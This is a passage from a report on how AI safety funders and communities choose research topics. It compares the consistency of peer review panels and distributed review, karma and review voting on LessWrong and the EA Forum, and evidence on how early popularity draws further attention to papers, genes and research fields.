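Much of the remaining difference may be noise. The researchers simulated 500 repeats of the applicants' review by resampling the scores. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that, on average, 5.5 of the ten winners won again. No proposal won every time, and almost three-quarters won at least once. A second, similar crowd would therefore have disagreed with the first about nearly half of the winners. Nobody ran a second panel, so the panel's consistency is unknown.

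Panels elsewhere have not been much more consistent. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, cites a study at the Dutch research council in which two panels judged the same proposals and agreed only a little more than expected by chance. At the European Southern Observatory, 172 astronomers took part in a trial of distributed review that did not affect who got telescope time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that agreement on the best quarter of proposals was about 40% for both the applicants and the panels, compared with 25% expected by chance.

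The largest comparison comes from ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile that receives more than seven times as many requests as it can grant. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analysed over 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. Until 2019, panels of six to eight scientists read the proposals and met to discuss the better ones. From 2021, applicants ranked ten proposals each without meeting, and every proposal had ten reviewers.

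Reviewers disagreed widely about the same proposal under both systems, and the panels' discussions only partly reduced the disagreement. Under distributed review, reviewers could read one another's comments and revise their rankings, but they changed only 6.5% of the rankings. The overall patterns hardly changed between the two systems. For example, applicants from Europe and North America did better than average under both, though East Asian applicants did somewhat better after the switch.

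Carpenter and Corvillón conclude that applicants can largely reproduce the overall pattern of panel rankings. That is useful to an organisation that can't recruit enough panellists, but applicants and panellists may agree partly because they share prejudices. The observatory began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it introduced distributed review, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

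Averaging more reviews would make such rankings more stable, but it might not solve the underlying problem. Stafford suspects that reviewers apply different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about possible impact. If so, an average score combines judgments of different qualities. Stafford suggests that reviewers might agree more on which projects have fatal flaws than on which are best. The trial gives this idea only slight support, since the overlap in simulated pairs of rankings was 37% for the worst quarter and 34% for the best.

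Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals. Stafford's team found no sign of this in the scores, and some reviewers gave competing proposals top marks. However, there were hints of tactical behaviour in the interviews. Applicants may have acted honestly partly because they didn't know how to gain an advantage. AI safety is a smaller field, where the same people apply to a few funders year after year, so they would have more opportunity to learn how.

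The US National Science Foundation tried one remedy in 2013. Each applicant ranked seven other proposals, and those whose rankings matched the overall result could have their own proposal moved up by up to two places. This discourages sabotage, but it also rewards reviewers for predicting what everyone else will like. An applicant who saw promise in a problem that the others dismissed would do better to rank it low, so the method is a poor fit for a funder looking for neglected problems.

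### Knowledge and partiality

The people who know an AI safety problem best often work on it, and may gain if it receives more money. A funder could try to avoid this bias by asking a larger number of outsiders. Suppose specialists overrate projects in their field by 10 points out of 100, and each specialist's rating also has a random error of 5 points. Averaging many specialists' ratings removes the random error but leaves the bias, so the squared error never falls below 100. If outsiders have no bias and a random error of 20 points, each outsider's rating has a squared error of 400. Averaging five independent outsiders' ratings would reduce this to 80, making them more accurate than any number of specialists.

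The Danish results give a reason to doubt that this would work. The reviewers without close expertise were accomplished scientists, yet their scores did not predict results. Averaging helps only if each outsider's rating contains some information about the project. If outsiders can't tell a sound plan for testing an AI supervisor from an unsound one, they will give both about the same average score, and adding more raters will only make that score more precise.

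A funder could instead ask specialists to rank projects within their field and ask people with less at stake to divide the money between fields. Specialists would still put the projects in the right order if they overrated everything in their field by the same amount. This division of work would be less effective if AI safety specialists resemble the Danish experts, whose top scores were the least accurate. It would also be hard to use for problems that few people study. Stafford points out that some subjects have only a handful of researchers, who are almost certain to be collaborators or rivals. In the Volkswagen trial, reviewers from nearby disciplines scored proposals no higher or lower on average than reviewers from distant ones, but that programme asked for interdisciplinary projects that outsiders could follow.

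Evidence that experts can predict citations does little to show that they can identify neglected AI safety problems. Interpretability has a far larger literature than multi-agent safety, so a new paper on it could be cited by far more researchers, even if a paper on multi-agent safety would add more to the field's knowledge. One of Franzoni and colleagues' measures compares papers with others from the same field and year, but it may not correct for this difference because both subjects could easily fall within the same broad field. A funder who used citations to decide which AI safety experts to trust would tend to choose people who are good at predicting what will be popular. Citation counts also leave out much of the research in blog posts and company reports, and a widely cited safety method may still fail in practice.

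The findings on disagreement carry over more easily, because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the right answer. If two panels judging the same AI safety applications agreed on only three winners out of ten, the funder would have little reason to think the tenth-ranked project was better than the eleventh.

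## Voting on research forums and in community funding rounds

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum have closely related voting systems. Forum readers vote on whatever they happen to open, whereas grant reviewers read the proposals a funder assigns them. Forum votes also help decide what other readers see.

### From votes to attention

A reader can give a post or comment an ordinary vote or, by holding down the button, a strong one. LessWrong asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A user's own karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written, and it determines how much their votes count. A guide by jimrandomh and other LessWrong users gives the values, including these:

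| User's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose three users with 25,000 karma each strongly upvote a post about checking AI supervisors, while 25 newcomers with no karma upvote a post about prompt injection. The first post gets 30 points and the second gets 25. The newcomers can't change this by voting strongly, because their strong votes are also worth one point until they have 10 karma. If the three experienced users had cast ordinary votes, the first post would have had only 6 points.

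LessWrong's front page has traditionally weighed a post's karma against its age. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives the formula, which comes from the technology site Hacker News:

score = karma ÷ (age + b)^a

The constants a and b set how fast posts sink. With a = 1 and b = 2 hours, values chosen only for illustration, the post on supervisors would score 5 after four hours (30 ÷ 6). A 22-hour-old post would need 120 points for the same score. If the few qualified readers of a specialised post visit once a week, the post may therefore sink before they can vote on it.

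The order of posts depends on more than karma. LessWrong's team gave posts on rationality and on understanding the world a default boost when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. EA Forum readers can raise or lower the ranking of whole topics for themselves, according to *Follow and filter topics and an update to the community*.

The LessWrong team also tried a commercial recommendation engine, which at first raised the share of readers who clicked on a post by 20–30%, mostly by showing them posts with provocative titles. The team responded by making the engine draw half its suggestions from posts more than a year old, then made an even mix of recent and recommended posts the default for logged-in users. Votes were little help in correcting the engine, because people voted rarely and gave the provocative posts at least as many votes as other new ones.

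The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team runs for AI safety researchers, gives posts a karma score separate from their LessWrong score. The posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can vote on them, but only votes from users with Alignment Forum voting rights change both scores. Readers can therefore compare the specialists' total with the wider community's, although the specialists' votes are part of both.

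LessWrong added separate votes for agreement in 2022, and the EA Forum soon followed. These votes let a reader upvote a well-argued comment and mark it as wrong without reducing the writer's karma. *Forum feature update* describes how the EA Forum later merged them with a set of reaction icons. Both sites introduced agreement voting only for comments, so an upvote on a post proposing a research agenda could still mean either that the reader agreed with the agenda or that they thought the post was well argued.

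### Voting again a year later

Every year, LessWrong users vote again on old posts. At the end of 2025, they considered posts from 2024. The announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, says the vote is meant to check whether ideas that excited people at the time still make sense. It adds that even when machine-learning experiments are easy to repeat, it is often unclear how much they reveal about the questions behind them, such as whether AI will kill everyone.

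The review has three stages:

1. Users nominate posts by voting for them. A post needs two positive votes to go further.
2. For a month, users write reviews explaining how a post helped them or where it went wrong.
3. Users vote on the posts that received at least one review. LessWrong's team treats the result as a strong guide to which posts to honour, but can overrule it.

Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so 500 points cover fifty votes of strength 4 or eleven of strength 9. This rewards people for spreading their votes, but someone with one strong opinion can still express it. In the review of 2018 posts, which allowed votes stronger than 9, one user used 465 points on a single downvote of strength 30.

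*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts. Of these, 196 had a review and a positive vote total, and 50 made the "Best of LessWrong" collection. Of the 363 voters, 135 cast six or more votes.

The organisers multiplied each review vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so a user with 25,000 karma had ten times the influence of a newcomer who filled in the same ballot. The review gives people time to reconsider, but it is only partly an independent check because it gives the most influence to those whose writing did well under ordinary karma voting. The weighting may matter less than this suggests, since in the second annual review the organisers found no major differences between the leading posts chosen by users with at least 1,000 karma and those chosen by all voters.

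Commenters on *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results* compared the first review's results with the posts' original karma. Among the roughly 75 finalists from 2018, the correlation between karma and the review vote was 0.355, so karma accounted for about 13% of the variation in the vote. The correlation was 0.425 without one outlier, a post with a score of −140, which commenters attributed more to dislike of its author than to its content.

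These figures could understate how well karma predicts later opinion, because they leave out the hundreds of posts that nobody nominated. They could also overstate it, because people mostly vote on posts they have read, and high-karma posts get more readers. One commenter noticed that the relationship seemed to fade above about 150 karma. Popular posts may have collected votes because they were already popular. Until June 2018, every vote also counted at the user's full strength, which could have inflated some scores.

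The organisers also published a separate ranking by Alignment Forum users. In that ranking, one technical post rose relative to others from the forum and reached the top ten overall. The post was about whether the simplest circuit for a task could contain a part with goals of its own. The separate count revealed a difference that the combined vote had hidden, though a single post can't show how far specialists and general readers differ.

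On the EA Forum, Nathan Young made a similar comparison in *Karma Police*. Users had voted in a "Decade Review" on which posts had been most valuable to them, and Young compared the top 150 with the top 371 posts by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. More than half of the review's top 150 were missing from the karma list. The rankings had a correlation of 0.47, but that figure depends partly on Young's choice to give every missing post a rank of 1,000.

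Both comparisons test karma against the later opinion of much the same community. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* compares karma with estimates of how much good each post did and finds a correlation of 0.4. But with only eight posts, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

A post can be useful for choosing research and still do badly in the review. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* counts 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma, so at most about one in seven could get into the top 50. One user bet play money against posts that seemed unlikely to last, such as April Fools' jokes, obituaries and fundraising appeals. The same user expected Apollo Research's list of 45 interpretability projects to fail, despite thinking it was a good post for the right reader. The user also doubted a list of technical safety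 research that the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to support. A newcomer choosing a project might learn more from either list than from an essay that thousands of people still enjoy a year later.

Reviewers also have a reason not to review bad posts. Any review qualifies a post for the final vote, so a critic who is the first to review a post may help it win. One user proposed that critical reviews should not count towards qualification. LessWrong does show well-received criticism beside the winners, as it did with a rebuttal to a leading post on AI control.

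### What karma measures

People who defend weighted voting mostly see karma as a rough sign of good judgement. In *Poll*, a 2025 discussion of whether users with more karma should have stronger votes, Toby Tremlett of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, called karma imperfect but very helpful. Tremlett usually agreed when voters had pushed a post below zero, and thought weighted votes helped make moderation sustainable. A LessWrong user recalls in *Vote Strength* that the system was partly meant to keep surges of new users from swamping the site.

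Critics answered that a busier Reddit forum about Excel manages with volunteer moderators. However, the EA Forum has had to deal with several scandals, which are rare on a forum about spreadsheets. Another user said that discussion seemed worse on effective altruism's own Reddit forum, where all votes count equally, but admitted that the forum might just attract different people.

A more serious worry is that popular views reinforce themselves. Suppose two camps of 67 and 33 people each upvoted only their own members, and voting power rose in direct proportion to karma. The larger camp would first earn about twice as much karma per member. It would then have twice as many voters, each casting votes twice as strong, which would give it about four times the smaller camp's voting power. This advantage would keep growing with further voting.

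LessWrong's vote-weighting scale slows this down considerably. If the larger camp's 67 members have 10,000 karma each and the smaller camp's 33 members have 5,000, their strong votes are worth 9 and 8 points. The larger camp can give a post 603 points and the smaller camp 264, a ratio of about 2.3 to one. The larger camp would still lead by about two to one if every vote counted equally, so most of its advantage comes from its size.

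*Revisiting the karma system* argues that a gradual scale doesn't remove the problem, particularly for comments, where one or two strong votes can decide the score. Its writer had published fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth 5. In another user's example, three people cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine people cast ordinary upvotes worth 2 each. The total is −6, even though three-quarters of the voters liked the comment. The nine could have voted strongly too, but they couldn't know they were in the majority.

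Weighted voting would be less of a concern if karma measured only quality, but karma also depends on how many readers a post can interest. Suppose 2,000 people see two posts. One discusses the community's culture, and 5% of readers upvote it, giving it 100 votes. The other is about hardware security, which only 100 of the readers understand. Even if 40% of those specialists upvote it, it gets only 40 votes.

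Voting puts posts about neglected problems at a particular disadvantage. Young argued that the posts with the most votes are those the typical member can follow and check, while specific criticisms that are hard to verify do worse. An EA Forum employee gave the example that readers readily discuss the site's font, which everyone sees, but have less to say about improving its fact-checking, which probably matters more.

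Some readers try to correct for karma's tendency to favour posts with broad appeal. One said they mostly read community posts, which took less effort, but saved almost all their upvotes for technical ones. Others thought it was fine for karma to measure broad appeal, since this helps people find posts they will enjoy. One of them expected many good posts to get little karma but thought that high-karma posts were usually good.

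Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that high karma was such a reliable sign of a sound argument. Once or twice a month, Shah saw a fairly popular post whose argument was clearly wrong and whose author probably already knew enough to see why. Shah listed examples from both LessWrong and the EA Forum, sorted by how clear the mistakes were, but did not say how many popular posts were sound, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the list. Some posts' karma began to fall after Shah explained the mistake, which suggests that earlier voters had missed it. These corrections depended on an expert having time to write a comment, and Shah often did not have time.

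Language models could eventually check many more posts than Shah can, but testing them against karma would defeat the purpose. In a project with Matt Brooks, Alejandro Botas had models grade the reasoning in about a quarter of EA Forum posts since the start of 2024. The grades correlated positively with karma, and the correlation was higher for stronger models. Botas took this as a sign that the models were detecting real quality, while acknowledging that karma is a flawed measure of it. If voters overlook the kind of mistake Shah described, the grades of a model that caught every such mistake would correlate less with karma.

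### EigenKarma

Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds tools for the AI safety community, designed EigenKarma, a voting system that shows each reader their own score for a post instead of a single public one. The score is based on the votes of people the reader trusts. Upvoting someone's work counts as a small sign of trust in that person, and some of that trust passes on to the people they have upvoted.

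Suppose, for illustration, that trust halves at each step. A reader who has upvoted Ana's work gives her votes a weight of 1. Ana has upvoted Ben and Chloe, so their votes have a weight of ½ for this reader. A post that Ben and Chloe both upvote scores 1, while a post with a million votes from people outside the network scores 0. A specialist in hardware security could use such a system to find posts that other specialists value, even if there are few such specialists.

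The designers suggested that grantmakers could start with some interpretability researchers and see which applicants they trusted. This would help a funder who had already chosen interpretability. It would be less useful for choosing between interpretability and agent foundations, because starting with researchers in either field would favour people those researchers already know, a problem that also arises when choosing an expert panel.

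In early 2023, the volunteers were testing EigenKarma in a few communities, including the AI safety organisation Apart Research. One commenter feared that it would encourage groupthink and shut out newcomers, whose work reaches nobody until someone trusted upvotes it. EigenKarma also had a privacy problem, because anyone could open a new account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. The designers thought they could make this harder but not impossible.

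### Votes that allocate money

Upvoting a post is free and carries no commitment, whereas votes in the EA Forum's donation election determine how a fund of donated money is divided. In 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism matched the first $5,000 of donations to the fund.

According to the EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* (2025), an organisation standing in that election had to publish a post during one week in November explaining what it would do with more money. It also had to be a registered charity in the United States or Britain, or have one as a sponsor. An independent researcher with a neglected idea would have needed a sponsor, and a problem that no organisation worked on could not appear on the ballot.

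Anyone who had opened a forum account before 24 October could vote. In ranked-choice elections like this one, the organisers usually eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfer its ballots to each voter's next choice. A project that many people consider fairly good but nobody ranks first can therefore drop out early.

The rules banned voting from several accounts but allowed tactical voting. *Donation Election 2025* (2025) gives the example of a voter who thinks the third-placed candidate is much worse than the fourth-placed one, and moves the fourth-placed candidate to the top of the ballot to help it overtake. This is a sensible way to influence where the money goes, but the final order may not reflect voters' views of each candidate's merits. The ballot's design could also distort the order. One voter complained that on a phone, swapping two organisations made the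 system rank everything listed above them as well.

Donors to the fund got no extra votes, and the organisers advised people not to donate if they had good reason to think their money would do more good elsewhere. *Donation Election Fund* gives private knowledge of a particular opportunity as one such reason. Someone who knew of two researchers with a good experiment and no money to run it would do better to pay for the experiment directly than to try to persuade hundreds of voters.

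No AI safety organisation was among the winners of the 2025 election, but the result doesn't show what voters thought of particular safety projects. The election was open to every cause, and ranking shrimp welfare first doesn't show whether a voter thinks control research deserves more money than interpretability. Only an election limited to AI safety could help with that choice, and even then most voters would be judging technical work outside their own field.

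The results also do not show whether voters choose better than professional grantmakers. A fair test would give both groups the same candidates and budget, as the Volkswagen Foundation did with its applicants and its panel, and then track what the winners achieved. In 2025 the voters delegated part of the choice, since one of the winners was a fund that makes its own grants to animal welfare projects.

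The election may direct more money through the attention it attracts than through the votes. In *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (2025), the organisers estimated that organisations raised between $130,000 and $150,000 by posting on the forum during the 2024 giving season. Individual donors decided where that money went after reading the posts. The total was about nine or ten times the roughly $15,000 that voters divided the following year.

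## How early popularity draws further attention

A post or research topic that gets attention early may attract more attention simply because people can see it is popular. This is called cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* traces the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton. In Merton's account, scientists choose what to read partly by the author's reputation, so two papers of equal merit can receive unequal recognition.

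### An urn with two topics

Suppose topics A and B are equally good and start with one supporter each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each joins a topic with probability equal to that topic's current share of supporters. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

If the first few newcomers all happen to choose A, its advantage grows as follows:

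| Newcomer | Supporters of A and B on arrival | Chance of joining A |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 2 and 1 | 2/3 |
| 3rd | 3 and 1 | 3/4 |
| 4th | 4 and 1 | 4/5 |

The first three newcomers all join A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and they are just as likely to all join B. They therefore agree half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if each had flipped a coin.

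After 98 newcomers, the topics have 100 supporters between them, and every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. One of the two topics has at least 75 supporters in about half of all runs. If newcomers chose by coin flip instead, this would happen less than once in a million runs.

Most of the difference comes from early chance. If A leads by 8 to 2 after eight newcomers, its expected share stays at 80% however many more people arrive. The first eight newcomers account for 80% of the variation in A's final share, the next 90 for another 18%, and everyone after them for the remaining 2%. Someone who saw only that 80% of researchers ended up working on A might reasonably but wrongly conclude that A was the better topic.

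Newcomers in this model never examine the topics themselves. If one in ten instead ignored the crowd and judged on merit, they would choose each of two equally good topics half the time. A's expected share would then fall from 80%, when it led by 8 supporters to 2, to about 69% by the time there were 1,000 supporters. If half of the newcomers judged for themselves, it would fall to about 53%. Independent judgement can therefore correct an accidental lead, but only slowly if few people exercise it.

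### Information cascades

People can also copy one another for good reasons. In an information cascade, which the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992, each person sensibly gives weight to earlier choices, but as a result the group loses the information that its later members have.

Suppose one of two topics is better, and each researcher has a private impression that is right 60% of the time. The researchers choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the impressions behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own impression.

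The first researcher thinks A is better and chooses it, and so does the second. The third thinks B is better but can infer that the first two favoured A, so it is sensible for the third to choose A as well. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have chosen A whatever their own impression. The fourth has the same reason to choose A, as does everyone after them. A hundred people may end up working on A based on the impressions of the first two.

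The first two researchers will both be right 36% of the time and both be wrong 16% of the time. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two are in the same position as the first two. The chance that a cascade eventually forms around the worse topic is therefore 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. If 101 researchers with independent errors voted in secret instead, the majority would be wrong only 2% of the time.

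### Songs in parallel worlds

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a popular topic would become popular again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether the same songs would become popular in separate groups of people. They built a website where visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how many times people in the same world had downloaded each song.

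In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the website showed the songs to each visitor in a random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, it listed the songs in the eight worlds by number of downloads. The median visitor listened to only one song, so a high place in the list could help a song get heard.

In both experiments by Salganik and colleagues, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people choosing independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the most popular songs were at the top.

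Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The measure makes sense for songs, because a song that people like when choosing alone is arguably a good one. It would be less suitable for research problems, which can be important even if few people find them interesting.

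### One early vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how much a single early vote could matter on a news discussion site. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments an upvote or a downvote. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an upvote, 1,942 got a downvote and 95,290 got neither. Because the votes had nothing to do with the content, any later difference between the groups had to come from the vote itself.

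According to MIT News, a random upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it, and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Random downvotes had no such lasting effect. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that some readers added further downvotes while others corrected the first one, and the two reactions cancelled out. Readers did not correct the random upvotes. A LessWrong post, *social influence bias and the karma system*, quotes the researchers' finding that comments with a random upvote received no more downvotes than usual.

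Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got a different result for downvotes:

| Experiment | Items | Effect of an early upvote on the final score | Effect of an early downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | +25% | No clear effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
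| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 96,486 | No clear effect | −37% |

How the sites order comments may explain the difference. Reddit ranks them by score, so after an early downvote fewer people may see a comment and have the chance to correct its score. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments only by time. LessWrong's front page takes karma into account, so an unfair early downvote on a post there could also reduce the chance that other readers see the post and reassess it. The Reddit averages are uncertain, however, because a few extremely popular items have a large effect on them.

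The effect of an upvote may also depend on the subject. Muchnik and colleagues found that early upvotes attracted more upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or information technology. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference was related to how subjective each subject is. If people copy others more when they can't easily check an answer, votes on which AI safety problem matters most could be particularly vulnerable to this effect, but these experiments did not test that.

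### Position in a list

Early attention can affect specialists as well as casual readers. Scientists in many fields post their papers on arXiv, a website that lists new work daily. During the period studied, the lists followed the order of submission and included whole abstracts, so readers could see only about two entries without scrolling. In *The Importance of Being First*, Dietrich (2007) found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list received about twice as many citations as papers further down.

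But authors could aim for the top by submitting just after the daily deadline, and they may have made the effort for their best papers. Dietrich (2008) therefore used submission times to separate papers that probably reached the top deliberately from those that got there by chance:

| Papers by authors in North and South America | Average citations |
|---|---|
| Top three places, submitted within five minutes of the deadline | 34.4 |
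| Top three places, submitted more than 90 minutes after the deadline | 26.2 |
| Places 26 to 30 | 22.0 |

The papers that reached the top by chance had on average 4.2 more citations than those far down the list, probably because they were easier to see. This is about a third of the total gap of 12.4. The rest of the gap suggests that authors could tell which of their papers would interest others. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found the same two effects using medians, which a few heavily cited papers can't distort. Astrophysics papers that came first by accident had a median citation count 44% higher than papers lower down.

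*It's Good to Be First* provides cleaner evidence, because authors had no practical way to influence where their papers were listed. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied a weekly email that the US National Bureau of Economic Research sent to more than 23,000 subscribers. The first paper in the list got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The bureau now randomises the order. Dietrich had warned that randomising arXiv's list would only change which papers readers missed, because there would still be too many to read.

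### Genes that few people study

Researchers can compare attention with signs of importance across the whole field of human genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes. From these features alone, they could predict the number of papers on each gene with a rank correlation of 0.64. The most useful features included the gene's length and how much of its product cells make, which affect how easily scientists can study it with traditional methods.

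The popular genes gained their early lead partly because scientists began with genes they could study. But the lead lasted after better methods became available. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

The most-studied genes were also three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as sensitivity to mutations that stop them working, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Under the logarithmic model of research returns, equally tractable genes should get attention in proportion to their importance, so this difference looks too large. The comparison is rough, because a gene four times as likely to show a sign of importance is not necessarily four times as important.

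*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examines the stage at which researchers abandon little-studied genes. Experiments can now test thousands of genes at once, whether or not anyone has studied them. Across 148 studies of gene activity, scientists identified 18,295 genes that responded in at least one experiment, but they mentioned only 161 in their titles and abstracts. Those 161 were much better studied than the others, and later papers citing these studies also concentrated on well-known genes.

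Since 2001, papers focusing on less-studied genes have typically received more citations, so fear of being ignored would be a poor reason to avoid them. Richardson and colleagues found no clear gain or loss, however, for the large-scale experiments themselves. Shared materials may be a better explanation. Scientists were more likely to highlight a gene if a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with genes) for it. Popular genes may have more plasmids because many laboratories study them, and those plasmids make the genes easier for other laboratories to study.

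Researchers kept these habits even at the start of an emergency. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early research on the disease overlooked genes that large-scale experiments had identified, unless scientists had already studied them more than other genes before the pandemic.

### Early grants

An early success can also affect who receives money later. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. They compared applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The two groups had almost the same review scores, so the award was nearly a matter of luck.

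| Outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant of €250,000. Yet winning did not detectably increase their publications or citations. Part of the funding gap arose because some losers stopped applying. But among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44% of the narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the narrow losers, so the first grant seems to have helped in other ways too. It may have impressed reviewers or given winners time to write better proposals.

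*Early-career setback and future career impact* discusses the possibility that failure leaves a stronger group, either by teaching useful lessons or by discouraging the less determined. If that happened in the Netherlands, merit would be even less likely to explain why the losers who applied again had a lower success rate.

A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), found a similar pattern when it compared 408 grant winners with 406 unsuccessful finalists. The winners later obtained more funding but did not publish more or receive more citations overall. Women who won did receive more citations than women who lost, so the money probably improved some researchers' prospects in ways beyond prestige. Stavropoulou and Viney adjusted for differences such as age and earlier funding but could not rule out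 unmeasured differences, so this evidence is weaker than the Dutch comparison.

An AI safety funder could create the same gap by treating a previous grant as evidence of ability. If two researchers had nearly equal scores in the first round, the winner would have an advantage in the second round that had little to do with merit.

### Popular subjects and reliable findings

A popular subject gets more scrutiny, but it also gives researchers more chances to get a false positive. Suppose a hypothesis is false and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting it. If 20 teams each test it once, the chance that at least one gets a false positive is 64%. If only the positive result is published, readers see an apparent discovery without the negative results that would cast doubt on it.

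Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, looked for this effect in more than 60,000 published statements about which yeast proteins interact. They checked the statements against large experiments that had tested nearly all possible interactions, regardless of how popular the proteins were. These experiments were about half as likely to confirm a reported interaction for the most popular proteins.

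Most of this drop seemed to come from competing teams testing the same possible interactions, as in the example of the 20 teams. Individual statements about these proteins were also slightly less reliable, perhaps because competition encouraged researchers to adjust their analysis until they got a positive result. But the large experiments could not detect every kind of interaction, so some of the unconfirmed findings may have been true.

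Repeated reports of the same interaction were a reason for confidence, even though a protein's popularity was a reason for caution about new findings. The large experiments confirmed about 8% of interactions that appeared in the literature fewer than three times, but up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times.

### Is AI research becoming narrower?

Several recent studies suggest that computer scientists are concentrating on fewer ideas. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) examines 7.2 million computer science papers published over 36 years and finds that bigger breakthroughs draw more of the field's attention, which reduces the variety of ideas that later breakthroughs depend on. More than half of the researchers who changed topic moved into AI. Reviewers' confidence in their judgements also fell by one point on a five-point scale,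 which may give them more reason to rely on other people's opinions.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and classes 45 as rising, 71 as stable and 34 as declining. It suggests that the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may have drawn attention away from other subjects. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers are becoming more alike, while the variety of topics in physics and mathematics has barely changed. Removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of an apparent decline in variety in health and life sciences, so more uniform writing can look like narrower research.

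*Paper Espresso* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about AI. It finds as many as 408 new topics a month and no fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly papers are spread among topics. The entropy of about 7.9 bits is equivalent to roughly 240 equally common topics. The two conclusions may be compatible, because researchers can apply the same kind of language model to hundreds of topics, which would give the field many subjects but few methods.

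The study also shows a limit of the urn model, in which a lead never fades. The median AI topic took eight months to peak and lost half of its prominence within the following month. Researchers may move on because they have answered the easy questions or because something newer has appeared. Popularity among authors also differed from popularity among readers. Large language models were the most common topic, at 13.6% of papers, but papers on some niche topics received two to four times as many upvotes.

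AI tools could add to the concentration if they lead many scientists towards the same ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) finds that ideas from AI agents covered 7.5% less ground than human papers in the same research areas. Different models often proposed overlapping ideas, so consulting several may not help much. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher for research using AI than for other research. AI methods may have narrowed this work, or scientists may have adopted them first for the few topics where they were most useful.

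### The case for concentration

Researchers benefit from working on the same problem. A laboratory that studies a popular gene can order materials instead of making them, and other laboratories are equipped to check its results. Shared tools can make a popular problem more tractable, which may partly offset the decline in how much each additional researcher adds.

Concentrated attention can also help a field exploit a good idea quickly. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* notes that the approach now dominating AI was for decades a minority programme that most of the field had rejected. Its later success shows that attention can move to a deserving idea, and that the field benefited from the few people who kept working on it while it was unpopular.

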